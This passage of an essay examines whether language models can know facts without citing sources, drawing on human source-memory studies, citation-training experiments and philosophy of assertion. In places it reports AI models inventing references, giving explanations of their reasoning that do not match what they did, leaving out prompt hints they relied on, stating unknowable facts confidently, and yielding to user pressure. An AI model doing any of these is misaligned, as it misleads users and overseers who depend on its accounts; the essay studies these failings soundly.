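The best test is to ask what the documents would look like if the claim were false. If Canberra were not the capital of Australia, people would have noticed. Politicians travel there to sit in parliament, governments need to know where to put their embassies, and visitors can see the government buildings. Atlases may copy one another, but many other documents come from people whose plans would have failed if the atlases were wrong. Broad agreement is good evidence for facts that many people have reason to check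 and can check in different ways, such as the locations of cities, the results of major elections and the boiling point of water.

Agreement among many documents adds little support when they all go back to one record or one person. This is common with the birthdays of obscure people, famous quotations, colourful anecdotes about historical figures and surprising statistics. A repeated claim can still be well founded if the original source was good. For example, if thousands of documents take a town's population from the same census, the figure is about as trustworthy as the census.

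This gives reliabilists a reason to distinguish among common facts. The description "this model answers a question about a common fact" covers both Canberra and the myth about the Great Wall, but frequency in the pretraining data is a much better guide to truth for facts that many people have checked separately. A belief about Canberra is better founded because so many people could have found a mistake, and the number of documents matters only as a rough sign of how many people could have.

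If ten genealogy websites copied Tunks's birthday from the obituary, a model would be more likely to learn the date, which would no longer appear only once in the training text. But if the obituary writer had misread the family's handwriting, the obituary and all ten copies would be wrong. Tunks's birth certificate would be better evidence than the ten copies.

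## What people and models can say about where they learned something

Suppose a woman says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a friend asks, "Where did you get that?" She could answer in at least four ways:

- She could recall the event of learning it, such as a geography lesson when she was nine.
- She could name a document that she knows states the fact, such as an atlas, even if she has never opened it.
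- She could find a document that supports it now, by looking it up on her phone.
- She could give the true causal history of her belief, meaning whatever actually put it in her head and kept it there.

These answers may all be different. Perhaps she remembers the lesson, but it was about New Zealand, and she learned the name from a television quiz. The atlas and the web page are still good evidence that Canberra is the capital, but neither is why she believes it.

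Holding language models to a standard that people don't meet would be unfair, so it helps to know how well people can say where they learned something.

### How people work out their sources

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) proposed in *Source Monitoring* that people infer where a memory came from using its contents, rather than reading the source from a label stored with it. This account has since guided much of the research.

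*Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story. If her memory includes a voice but no pictures, she may conclude she heard it on the radio. Other clues include the place, the time, how she felt and how much thinking she did. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of real events tend to include more sights and sounds, while those of imagined events include more traces of mental effort.

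People also infer a source from what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that she must have read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics, even if she has no memory of reading it there. Such inferences are often right, because left-wing newspapers print left-wing claims, but they fail when a source prints something unusual for it.

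Mistakes about sources can be trivial. An encyclopedia article also titled *Source Monitoring* mentions people who tell a joke to the person they heard it from. But someone can also be wrong about whether he has a source at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, in which a painter paints a detailed farmyard scene that he believes he made up. In fact he saw that farmyard as a child, and seeing it helped cause the painting, though he would sincerely deny it.

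### Facts that outlast their sources

In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described reading a story to a woman with severe amnesia. A few minutes later she could recall some of the details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and thought the details had passed through her mind. Psychologists call this source amnesia. The term comes from a 1966 study by Evans and Thorn, who found that hypnotised people could sometimes recall obscure facts without remembering that the experimenter had told them.

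Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, measured how often people remember a fact but not where they learned it. Two experimenters told people invented facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, which nobody could have learned anywhere else. Eight patients with severe memory disorders were asked each question again after only one or four other questions. Twenty-four students heard a list of 54 invented facts, and half took the test after 20 minutes and the other half after a week. Everyone had to say where they had learned each answer. The experimenters also asked about well-known facts, so that "school" or "television" would sometimes be a sensible reply.

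| Group | Facts recalled | Named the right experimenter | Named the wrong experimenter | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, after seconds or minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, after 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, after a week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

(The last three columns are shares of the facts that people recalled.)

The fairest comparison is between the patients and the students who waited a week, because they recalled about the same number of facts. The students nearly always knew that one of the two experimenters had told them each fact, but they weren't much better than chance at saying which one, even with both experimenters sitting in the room. The patients often had no idea that either experimenter had told them anything.

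Some people who had forgotten where they learned a fact named a false source. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats, but said she had read it in a newspaper article. When patients named neither experimenter, they invented a source 30% of the time and otherwise said they had guessed or worked out the answer. The students who were tested after a week named a false outside source in all 13 such cases, though interviews suggested that some of them had treated "television" and "guessing" as roughly the same answer.

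People can also have poor source memory for things they remember almost perfectly. In an earlier experiment that Schacter's team describes, students went to two different rooms and looked at photographs of faces in each. Two days later they recognised 96% of the faces but picked the right room only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1991), in *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging*, tested whether healthy older people forget sources faster than facts. Participants watched a video in which a man and a woman read out invented facts. Some older people watched it extra times so that they recalled as many facts as students did. These older people were still worse than the students at remembering who had said what when each speaker had read a long run of facts before the other took over, but not when the speakers had alternated at random.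 So source memory can lag behind memory for facts, but how far depends on how people learned them.

### From remembering to just knowing

Psychologists and philosophers distinguish episodic memory, the memory of events you experienced, from semantic memory, the memory of facts. You may remember that Plato taught Aristotle, but you can't remember him doing it, because you weren't there. You could in principle remember the lecture where you first heard it.

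Conway, Gardiner and colleagues (1997), in *Changes in memory awareness during learning*, studied how students' memory of what they are taught changes over time. First-year psychology students took multiple-choice exams after four lecture courses and three courses in research methods. For each answer, they also said whether they remembered learning it, just knew it, found it familiar or were guessing. In the exams after the lecture courses, the best students had more answers that they remembered learning than the other students did. When the students retook one of those exams later, the best students instead had more answers that they just knew.

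The strongest students seem to have kept the facts but forgotten the occasions when they learned them. Conway and colleagues interpret this as a shift from episodic to semantic memory. In the methods courses, the best students already gave more "just know" answers at the first exam, perhaps because students who practise a method on many examples lose track of the separate occasions sooner.

The shift isn't universal. *Memory awareness and schematization* (2001) found it in a methods course but not in a lecture course. *Tracking the R-to-K shift* (Dewhurst, Conway and Brandt, 2009) also found it, testing people's recognition four times between five minutes and six months after study. "Remember" answers dominated the first test and then declined, while "know" answers increased. Both kinds were more accurate than answers people described as familiar or as guesses.

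For people, then, forgetting the source can be a normal part of learning a subject well, and everyday language allows for this. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, members of the public were asked what remembering and knowing meant to them. They associated remembering with going back to a particular experience, and knowing with familiarity, confidence and mastery.

### When people do keep track

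People seem to leave most of their beliefs without "source tags" and work out the source later if they need it, according to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* (Mahr, Mascaro and colleagues, 2021). Even then, the right answer may be unclear. Someone who watched a forecast and believes it will rain tomorrow could say that she saw the map, that the presenter told her or that she worked it out.

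Mahr and colleagues tested whether disagreement prompts people to look for a source, using 100 children aged three and four. Each child either looked inside a box or heard from an experimenter what was in it. A puppet cat then asked what was in the box, agreed or disagreed with the child's answer, and asked, "How do you know?" Four-year-olds gave the right source more often when the cat had disagreed with them, but three-year-olds didn't. The disagreement must have affected how hard the four-year-olds searched their memories or how carefully they answered, rather than what they stored, because it came after they had learned what was in the box.

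Adults also pay more attention to sources when they have a reason to. *Beware of vested interests* reports an experiment on how people judge scientific evidence, in which only 58% of participants noticed or remembered who had made the claim they were judging. The paper cites evidence that people mostly ignore sources unless someone prompts them or the claims conflict, and that they better remember sources who have behaved dishonestly.

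People remember distinctive sources more easily. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan describe an experiment in which three speakers appeared either on one television screen or on three separate ones. Separate screens made it much easier to remember who had said what, but didn't improve memory for the statements themselves.

None of this would help people much in remembering where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, since hardly anyone disputes it and they hear it from many forgettable sources. An ordinary adult asked for her source would probably name an atlas or look it up on her phone. She might remember where she learned Harold Tunks's birthday if she had read his obituary recently or argued with a neighbour about his age.

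### What an ordinary model can answer

Pretraining changes a model's weights but leaves it with no memory of being trained. A model that claims to have read about Canberra in an atlas is therefore, at best, inferring a likely source from the kind of fact involved, like the person who credits the left-wing newspaper. The inference may well be right, because the training text probably included atlases. A similar inference about Tunks's birthday would be much less reliable, because the date could have come from an obituary, a family history website or a parish newsletter.

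A language model can't trace how it learned a fact any better than a person can. Researchers can estimate which training texts contributed by using influence functions, or search for matching text with a tool like OLMoTrace, but both methods need the training text, which the model can't consult. A model with retrieval can find a document that supports the fact now, as a person with a phone can.

Without retrieval, a model can still name a document that states the fact, and it doesn't need to remember training on that document to do so. It can know that a certain encyclopedia has an article on Canberra the way it knows any other fact, just as a student can know that Darwin wrote about finches without having read him. But models have often named documents that don't exist.

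### Invented references

In *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked two versions of ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and the newer GPT-4 invented 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantial errors, such as a wrong date or volume number.

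References are hard for a model to remember because they are arbitrary facts, like birthdays, that it can't work out, and many papers are mentioned only a few times in the training text. But references all follow the same pattern of surnames, a year, a sober title and a journal name, so a model that has learned the pattern can produce a convincing example for any topic. Familiar authors make this problem worse, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly attributed a paper to Andrej Karpathy.

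Both versions of ChatGPT are now long out of date. Today's assistants can usually search for references, which should prevent most made-up references. Even with search, they can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

The patient who said she had read about Henry Fonda in a newspaper made a mistake similar to that of a model that invents a reference. Her answer was less misleading, because "a newspaper" is vague enough that a listener might suspect she was unsure. An invented reference includes page numbers, which people normally give only if they have looked at the document.

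### Teaching a model to cite its training text

The best way to test whether a model could remember its sources is to train it on documents with identifying codes, as Khalifa and colleagues did. They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on 100,000 short documents. Each document mixed facts about two to four invented people, and its code combined the first three letters of their surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers then trained the model to cite the codes for half of the documents and tested it on the other half.

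Where the code appeared mattered a great deal. When it appeared only at the beginning or end of each document, the model learned the facts but could hardly cite the documents it hadn't practised on. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the code to the whole document rather than to each fact. When they repeated the code after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the new questions correctly. For 47.3% of those correct answers, its first choice among 100,000 codes was right.

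The surnames helped the model only a little. Its lists of likely codes for two people with the same surname overlapped very little, and with random eight-digit codes it still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. However, the software allowed it to produce only codes that existed, so it could not cite a made-up document.

Repeating the codes increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A less demanding version put the code once at the end of each document and trained the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it. This harmed the model's prose less but made every answer longer. Both versions also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Documents with more facts were harder to cite.

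These results come from artificial text in which each fact appears in exactly one document. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic material, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, and trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights to cite it without retrieval. Only adding a code to each document worked less well than also training on new text that restated the facts in various ways and gave the models practice in going from source to fact and from fact to source. This extra text improved citation precision by up to 30.2%. Performance was still rising when there was 16 times as much extra text as original text.

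Nobody is likely to multiply trillions of tokens by 16 just to get citations. Khalifa and colleagues suggest the more practical course of adding codes only to sources that developers already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia.

Training of this kind would distinguish two otherwise indistinguishable models, one that learned Tunks's birthday from an obituary and one that learned it from a hoax. Each model would see the date with a different code attached, so the two would end up with different weights and each could give its own source. For Canberra, though, a model might learn to cite one reliable encyclopedia article every time, which would be a good reference but not the reason for its answer.

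### Explanations that don't match the process

Explaining an answer means reporting what caused it, and models often get this wrong even when they have only just produced the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a simple example in which the model correctly added 36 and 59. One group of its features estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digits, 6 and 9, give a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

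The model's explanation is a reasonable description of how people add, and the training text must contain many like it. The model had learned both to add and to explain addition, but nothing in its training had tied the explanation to how it actually added.

A model can also leave out a source that is in its prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Forgetting can't explain these omissions, because the hint was still in the prompt.

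Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons that models give with the reasons their choices reveal. They asked four families of models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on everything. The model had to pick one and name the attribute that mattered most. From 400 such problems, each asked in several versions, the researchers estimated how heavily the model weighed each attribute:

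log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + the sum over attributes of β × (A's level − B's level)

Each β is the weight of one attribute, and β₀ accounts for any general preference for the option labelled A. Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety, with β₀ at zero. Drug A is two levels safer than drug B, which adds 2.0, and one level less effective, which subtracts 1.5. If the drugs are otherwise equal, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.5, and the model should choose A about 62% of the time. Safety is the attribute that most favours A, so if the model chooses A and gives a different reason, that reason doesn't match the weights.

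On 100 new problems, the formula predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time, but the attribute a model named matched the one the formula picked out only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning first to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning. Reasoning improved agreement on every topic for three of the four model families, but the reasoning version of the fourth, Ministral, did worse.

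The formula only estimates what drove each choice, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the formula and not in the models' answers. When two attributes count almost equally, naming the second is hardly a mistake. The models' reasons were also far from random. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models named border thickness in about 0.2% of cases. A stated reason is therefore some evidence of the real one, but much weaker evidence than a record of it.

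Models are probably no better at explaining where they learned something in training than at explaining how they add 36 and 59. The features that do the addition are active just before the model explains itself, so an accurate explanation could at least draw on them. But the model may have been trained on the document it learned a fact from months earlier, and that training may have left only small changes to the weights.

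### Keeping facts outside the weights

Some researchers avoid the problem by storing facts where people can read them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models to look up specific facts in a database while they write. The database stores each fact as a name, a relation and a value, so the entry for Tunks would be something like

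(Harold Tunks, date of birth) → 9 March 1931

To build it, they had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then used those examples to train a smaller model that marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million entries. They inserted the lookups into the training text and left the values out of the loss, so the model was trained to look up Tunks's date of birth but not to predict the date. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a query, the software fetches the closest entry, and the model continues writing.

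A model with 382 million weights, trained with lookups, scored 31.9% on a measure of how many facts in its short biographies were correct, with a penalty for very short answers. An identical model trained without lookups scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%. Deleting the entry for a fact is enough to make the model forget it, and in tests this left the rest of its knowledge intact.

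The database handles simple facts, such as birthdays, much better than explanations. It can hold the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but not an account of why the Australians chose it over Sydney and Melbourne. Ordinary retrieval, which fetches whole passages, can supply that account. Retrieval also completed 75.8% of simple factual statements correctly, against 58.7% for the database, although the database gave better biographies. The database also requires someone to mark up the entire training text, and any error the marking model makes in an entry will carry into every answer that uses it.

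An entry shows which fact the model looked up, but the format has no place for the fact's source. Adding a source would be easy for Tunks, while the entry for Canberra would need either a very long list of documents or a decision about which ones to include.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to keep facts about particular people and places out of the model. Before training, they replaced names in the text with placeholders such as "PERSON184", so the model could learn from "Canberra is the capital of Australia" only that one place is the capital of another. Software also replaces the names in each question and document given to the finished model, then restores them in its answer.

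Without documents, these models can answer very few factual questions. On one test of simple facts, a model with 3 billion weights scored 3.8%, compared with 40.3% for a normal model of the same size. But they use documents better than normal models do. When a keyword search supplied Wikipedia passages, a model with 1.7 billion weights answered 44.9% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for its normal counterpart. With an optional search tool, the share of its answers that lacked support fell from 21.5% to 13.2%. It also declined to answer more often, which is sensible when the passages don't contain the answer.

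A model like this can almost always show a source, because it has hardly anything else to go on. There are exceptions because the software missed 10–13% of names, and a phrase like "the 44th President" identifies someone without naming him. But the model can't name the capital of Australia unless someone gives it a document. The experiments used small models that the researchers trained further for each test, so it is unclear how much a leading model would gain from the same treatment or how much general ability it would lose.

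### What no training could supply

Ordinary training leaves out much of the information about sources that models could otherwise report. Developers could attach identifying codes to documents, keep facts in a database with a column for sources, or log which documents went into each training step. A system with such a log could truthfully report when it trained on Tunks's obituary, much as someone who keeps a diary can say where she was on a day she has forgotten.

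The same may be true of accurate self-explanation. A model learns how people add from text they wrote, and pretraining doesn't reward it for describing its own method. Researchers who can see the method a model actually uses could try training it on correct descriptions of that method. They would have to check that the model was describing what it did in each new case and not repeating a memorized description, but the experiments so far don't rule out that this could work.

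Ordinary training, however, loses some information about sources. Without codes, the obituary model and the hoax model have the same weights, so questioning either model or examining its weights couldn't reveal which document it learned from. Finding out would require the training text or a record of it. A person who has completely forgotten where she read something usually has no such record.

Even perfect records wouldn't trace a model's knowledge that Canberra is Australia's capital to the single source people tend to want. They would list a vast number of documents that together taught the model the fact. Most Australians probably didn't learn it from a single source either, because they have heard the name in lessons, news bulletins and conversations since they were small.

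## What a speaker who claims to know owes the listener

A person can know something without telling anyone. But once she tells someone, especially by saying "I know", the listener may act on it, so it is fair to ask what she owes him. If she always owes him the name of a source, most adults should not claim to know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and neither should a language model working from its weights.

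### "How do you know?"

The philosopher J. L. Austin examined this question in *Other Minds* (1946). Suppose someone says there is a bittern, a marsh bird with a booming call, at the bottom of the garden. If a friend asks how she knows, she could say that she grew up in the fens, that she heard it, that the gamekeeper reported it, or that she can tell by the booming. Austin treats all of these as ordinary answers, and only the one about the gamekeeper names a source. "I grew up in the fens" gives a general reason to trust her about marsh birds, much like a model's reply that it trained on a lot of text about geography.

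Austin sounds stricter about facts that people get from others, which are nearly all the facts a model has. He says that we know such things "at second hand" when we can cite an authority who was in a position to know, such as *The Times* for the date of an election or Herodotus for the Persian defeat at Marathon. He never says that this is the only way to know something at second hand. If it were, people would lose most of their general knowledge as they forgot where they had read it. He also observes that people often know things quite well but can hardly say what they know them from. His examples are things people recognise, such as the smell of tar, so the remark doesn't settle whether people still know what they have read after forgetting the source.

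Austin holds that listeners may trust a speaker unless they have a concrete reason not to, and that an objector has to say what is missing. Suppose a birdwatcher identifies a goldfinch by its red head. Her companion can fairly object that woodpeckers have red heads too, but he can't keep repeating that her evidence isn't enough. Austin writes, "Enough is enough: it doesn't mean everything." She doesn't have to show that the bird isn't stuffed unless something suggests that it might be.

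Many philosophers now defend a similar idea, which they call entitlement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, people may have a right to beliefs from memory or testimony even without available evidence for them.

But a claim can go unchallenged without being knowledge. Longworth (2016), in *Enough is Enough*, argues that Austin was describing only part of what knowing requires, and that he didn't mean the birdwatcher could know she had seen a goldfinch without being in a position to know that it wasn't stuffed. A model that learned Harold Tunks's birthday from a hoax that happened to give the right date doesn't know the birthday, even if no one ever questions it.

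Austin suggests that "I know" works like "I promise". A speaker who says she is sure speaks only for herself, and others can accept what she says or not. If she says she knows, she gives them her word. They can then claim to know it too, on her authority, and she may be responsible for the trouble they get into if she spoke carelessly. She also can't say "I know it is so, but I may be wrong". She doesn't have to avoid saying "I know" just because everybody is fallible, but she should avoid it when she has a concrete reason to think she may be wrong in this case. By this standard, a model that has information about how badly models do on obscure people's birthdays should not say that it knows when Tunks was born, but that information gives it no reason to hold back about Canberra.

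### Asserting only what one knows

People seldom actually say "I know". They just say that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that even a plain statement like this is subject to a rule:

One must: assert that p only if one knows that p.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for Williamson's rule that people should assert only what they know. "How do you know?" is a fair response to a plain statement, even if the speaker never mentioned knowing it. Someone who is asked whether the library is open and isn't sure will say "I don't know", although the question was about the library and not about her. Most people also think it wrong to tell someone flatly that his lottery ticket has lost before the result is out, even if the odds against it are millions to one. Williamson's rule explains why, if we agree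 that the speaker doesn't know the ticket has lost.

The lottery example also applies to birthdays. A model that had learned nothing about Harold Tunks could say that he wasn't born on 4 June, and it would have a 364 in 365 chance of being right, or about 99.7%. It still wouldn't know this, so under Williamson's rule it shouldn't say it without adding that the claim is based only on probability.

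The rule allows anyone who knows a fact to state it, whether or not she can say how she learned it. Some philosophers prefer weaker rules, which require only that a statement be true, or only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe. Jennifer Lackey defends a rule of the second kind with cases in which a speaker recognises that the evidence for a claim is excellent but doesn't believe it for some unrelated reason. For example, a teacher might explain evolution correctly to her class although her religion keeps her from believing in it. If Lackey is right that the teacher does nothing wrong, a speaker can properly state something she doesn't believe. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs then doesn't have to object to everything they state for that reason alone.

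Mikkel Gerken's rule comes closest to requiring a source. For a central kind of assertion, he says the speaker must be able to give reasons, and the context determines how good they must be. "Any atlas will confirm it" seems good enough for a claim about Canberra. For Tunks's birthday, a listener could fairly expect the speaker to mention an obituary or a birth certificate. Even then, a supporting document is enough, whether or not it influenced the speaker.

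### Picking out good informants

Edward Craig started from the listener's needs. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), he asked why people would have come up with a concept of knowledge in the first place, and his answer was that they needed a way to pick out good informants. Kusch and McKenna, in *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology*, list the marks of a good informant on Craig's account. She is:

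- likely enough to be right for the inquirer's current needs;
- honest;
- able to get the inquirer to believe her;
- accessible here and now;
- understandable;
- detectable by the inquirer as a good informant on this question.

Suppose some villagers want to know whether a tiger is coming. A man at the top of a tree is a promising person to ask, because the villagers can see that he has a good view. Craig calls being up a tree an indicator property, meaning one that an inquirer can detect and that reliably correlates with being right. Naming a source can also be an indicator property, but it has no special status on this account.

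The mark about current needs explains why the same answer can be good enough for one listener and not for another. If a model's answers about obscure birthdays are right 85% of the time when repeated attempts agree, it may be a good informant for someone pencilling a date into a family tree, but it isn't one for the mason about to carve Tunks's headstone.

Craig thought that the concept of knowledge developed from this one by becoming less dependent on any particular listener. People began to recommend informants to others, whose needs might be greater than their own, so the standard rose until it would satisfy even a very demanding inquirer. A recommendation could also replace a visible sign like the tree. Someone can therefore know a thing even if the person asking cannot tell that she does. Craig also never meant the six marks as strict conditions. But a listener still needs some sign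 that a speaker knows before he can sensibly rely on her, and such signs are hard to find with a language model.

### Facts that scholars don't cite

Academic writing has stricter rules about sources than conversation does, yet scholars don't cite common knowledge. A historian needs a reference for a figure she found in an archive, but not for the statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The usual rule of thumb is that a fact needs no reference if most readers already know it or could easily find it in many general reference works.

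When the historian cites no source for the capital of Australia, nobody infers that she doesn't know it. Her references let readers check her claims, and they credit whoever made a discovery. Readers can check the capital almost anywhere, and no scholar is owed credit for it. Tunks's birthday is different because readers can check it in very few places, which they probably won't find without being told.

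This custom assumes that the historian could produce a reference if her editor asked for one. Some philosophers think that assertion in general carries duties of this kind, which arise only after the speaker makes the claim. A model can meet such a duty if it has a search tool, and if it doesn't, it can suggest looking in an atlas, which is nearly as useful. If it has to supply an exact reference from memory, it may invent one, so requiring it always to name a source could easily make its answers less honest.

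The custom of leaving common knowledge uncited can protect popular errors. A writer who thinks everybody knows that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon won't look for a reference, and so won't discover that the claim is false. Models also answer people from all over the world, and a fact that is common knowledge in Sydney may be new to readers in Oslo. A better test of whether a model can omit a source is whether readers could easily check the fact themselves.

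### Reasons to ask more of a model

None of these accounts requires a person to name a source for the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital. A critic could accept this and still want a higher standard for language models, arguing that listeners lack the usual means of protecting themselves.

One of these is a speaker's track record. We learn over the years that one neighbour is reliable about local history and another makes things up. Someone using a model for the first time has no such experience, and by the time she gains some, the developer may have replaced the model. But researchers can ask the same model thousands of questions, which nobody could do with a neighbour, and developers could make the results easy to find for each kind of question. Those results would help a user with Canberra far more than a reference would, though they wouldn't help her much with Tunks.

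Models also speak to millions of people. A 1% error rate across ten million answers produces 100,000 wrong answers, whether they come from ten million people or one model. But people make different mistakes and can correct one another, whereas everyone who asks the model the same question may get the same mistake. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, worry that reliance on similar models will make people's ways of gathering and judging information more uniform, which would leave fewer people able to notice an error. Encyclopedias already have similar influence, and we expect their publishers to check facts more carefully than a neighbour would. It seems right to expect the same of developers. References help because they let outsiders find mistakes, and they are most useful for the facts that a model is most likely to get wrong.

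Tone is less help with models than with people, because a person who is guessing often hesitates, while a model can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that had no access to a clock but stated the time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user questioned the answer, the model admitted that it couldn't know. DeVilling blames training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer a confident and complete answer to an admission of ignorance.

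Good calibration doesn't solve this problem if the model doesn't express its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on those answers, but if it words every one as "The answer is X", users have no warning about the 15 that are wrong. The obvious remedy is to make the wording match the confidence.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model may not be answerable for what it says. If saying "I know" is a kind of promise, the speaker must be able to break it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think models straight from pretraining fail the first requirement, though later training for correctness may change that. The second is a problem because a person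 who misleads others can lose their trust or be fired, and it is unclear what a model could lose.

Many philosophers would hold a chatbot's owner responsible for what it says. This works well when a shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, since the chatbot speaks for the shop. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues, however, that we can make sense of our conversations with chatbots only by attributing what they say to the chatbots themselves. We would then have to stretch our notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* calls plausible but inaccurate answers "careless speech" and argues that the law should require providers to reduce it.

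We can hold a model's answers to a standard without settling whether models make assertions. DeVilling thinks that models lack beliefs and don't know things in the way people do, but proposes to judge their outputs as knowledge claims anyway. If a model with no tracking data writes that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified whatever is going on inside the model. Readers judge books in the same way. *Large Language Epistemology* points out that nobody thinks a textbook knows anything, but people trust a good one because they trust its authors. A model has no comparable set of authors who can vouch for it, so its developer has to do more to vouch for it.

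Developers currently tend to display a standing notice that the model can make mistakes. By Austin's standard, this is like adding "but I am only human" to a promise. The notice applies to every answer, so it gives no reason to doubt any particular one.

These four worries justify more testing, franker wording and access to search, and they make it reasonable to expect a source for rare facts. I don't think they require a source every time a model mentions a well-known fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

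### "You only say that because it was in your training data"

Some critics would reply that the model has no right to its claim about Canberra in the first place, because it is only repeating what it trained on. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

1. The model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia only because its training data contained that claim.
2. If the data had named Sydney instead, the model would have said "Sydney" with the same confidence and would not have noticed anything wrong.
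3. The model can't check its data without relying on what it learned from them.
4. Nobody in that position knows what they are talking about.
5. So the model doesn't know that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

The model says "Canberra" because of its training data, but it is misleading to say that it does so only because of the data. The data contain the claim because Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, and people who worked there, visited or reported from there wrote about it. A full explanation of the model's answer therefore leads back through the documents to the city itself, whereas for the myth about the Great Wall it would lead back only to people repeating one another.

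Different data would have produced a different answer, but the same is true of a woman whose teachers, atlases and newspapers had all named Sydney as the capital. Both cases change the evidence and leave the fact the same. Robert Nozick suggested a better test, which is to ask what someone would believe if the fact itself were different. If the Australians had put their parliament in another city, the atlases and the training data would name that city. This test also distinguishes our two models of Harold Tunks. If he had been born on another day, his family would presumably have given the newspaper that date and the obituary model would have learned it, while the hoax would still have given 9 March.

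A model with a search tool can check its claims against documents it never trained on. It can't show that its whole way of forming beliefs is reliable without relying on it, but neither can people. Unlike a model, a person could fly to Canberra, but hardly anyone who knows the capital of Australia learned it by going there. *Large Language Epistemology* compares a model to a person who has lived her whole life on a spaceship, reading about forests. She would probably make some odd mistakes when drawing her own conclusions, but according to the essay she should be very reliable about anything she had read directly, which would include the name of a capital city.

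The remaining claim is that nobody can know a fact without being able to name its sources. If that were true, hardly anyone alive would know that the Persians lost at Marathon. A thorough sceptic may accept this, but the argument then applies to people as much as to language models.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar argument about a goldfinch: you don't know that the bird isn't stuffed, and if you don't know that, you don't know that it is a goldfinch. *Austin's Way with Skepticism Revisited* maintains that Austin would have felt no need to choose which premise to reject, because nobody had given him a special reason to suspect a stuffed bird. A user can likewise properly challenge a model by giving it a special reason to doubt its claim. "You trained on data" is too general to be such a reason, but a user would raise a serious objection to what a model says about Tunks by telling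 it, "You trained on five family history websites that copied that date from a chatbot."

Even a successful argument that a model does not know a fact would not show that the model is wrong to believe it. Austin noticed that a bad answer to "How do you know?" invites the reply "Then you don't know", whereas a bad answer to "Why do you believe that?" invites "You oughtn't to believe it". Even if a model does not count as knowing that Australia's capital is Canberra, it would still have excellent grounds for believing so, and it could say "almost certainly Canberra". It would have no reason to fall back on a probability of 50%. Giving 50% each to Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne would make a total of 150%, although only one of them can be the capital.

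### Sixteen models under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla found in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) that models often lose this argument. They chose five plain truths: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, Madrid rather than Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

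Each conversation opened with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied up to 20 turns of pressure, without offering any evidence against the fact in question. The pressure came in several forms:

- Some prompts appealed to friendship. They asked the model to trust the user instead of the anonymous texts it had trained on.
- Others attacked its standing as a knower, with claims such as that it had only learned a pattern and couldn't check its data.
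- Some turned its earlier concessions against it. If it had admitted to being uncertain about one thing, they demanded the same uncertainty about everything.
- The rest criticised its way of arguing, for example by accusing it of conceding a point and then gracefully changing the subject.

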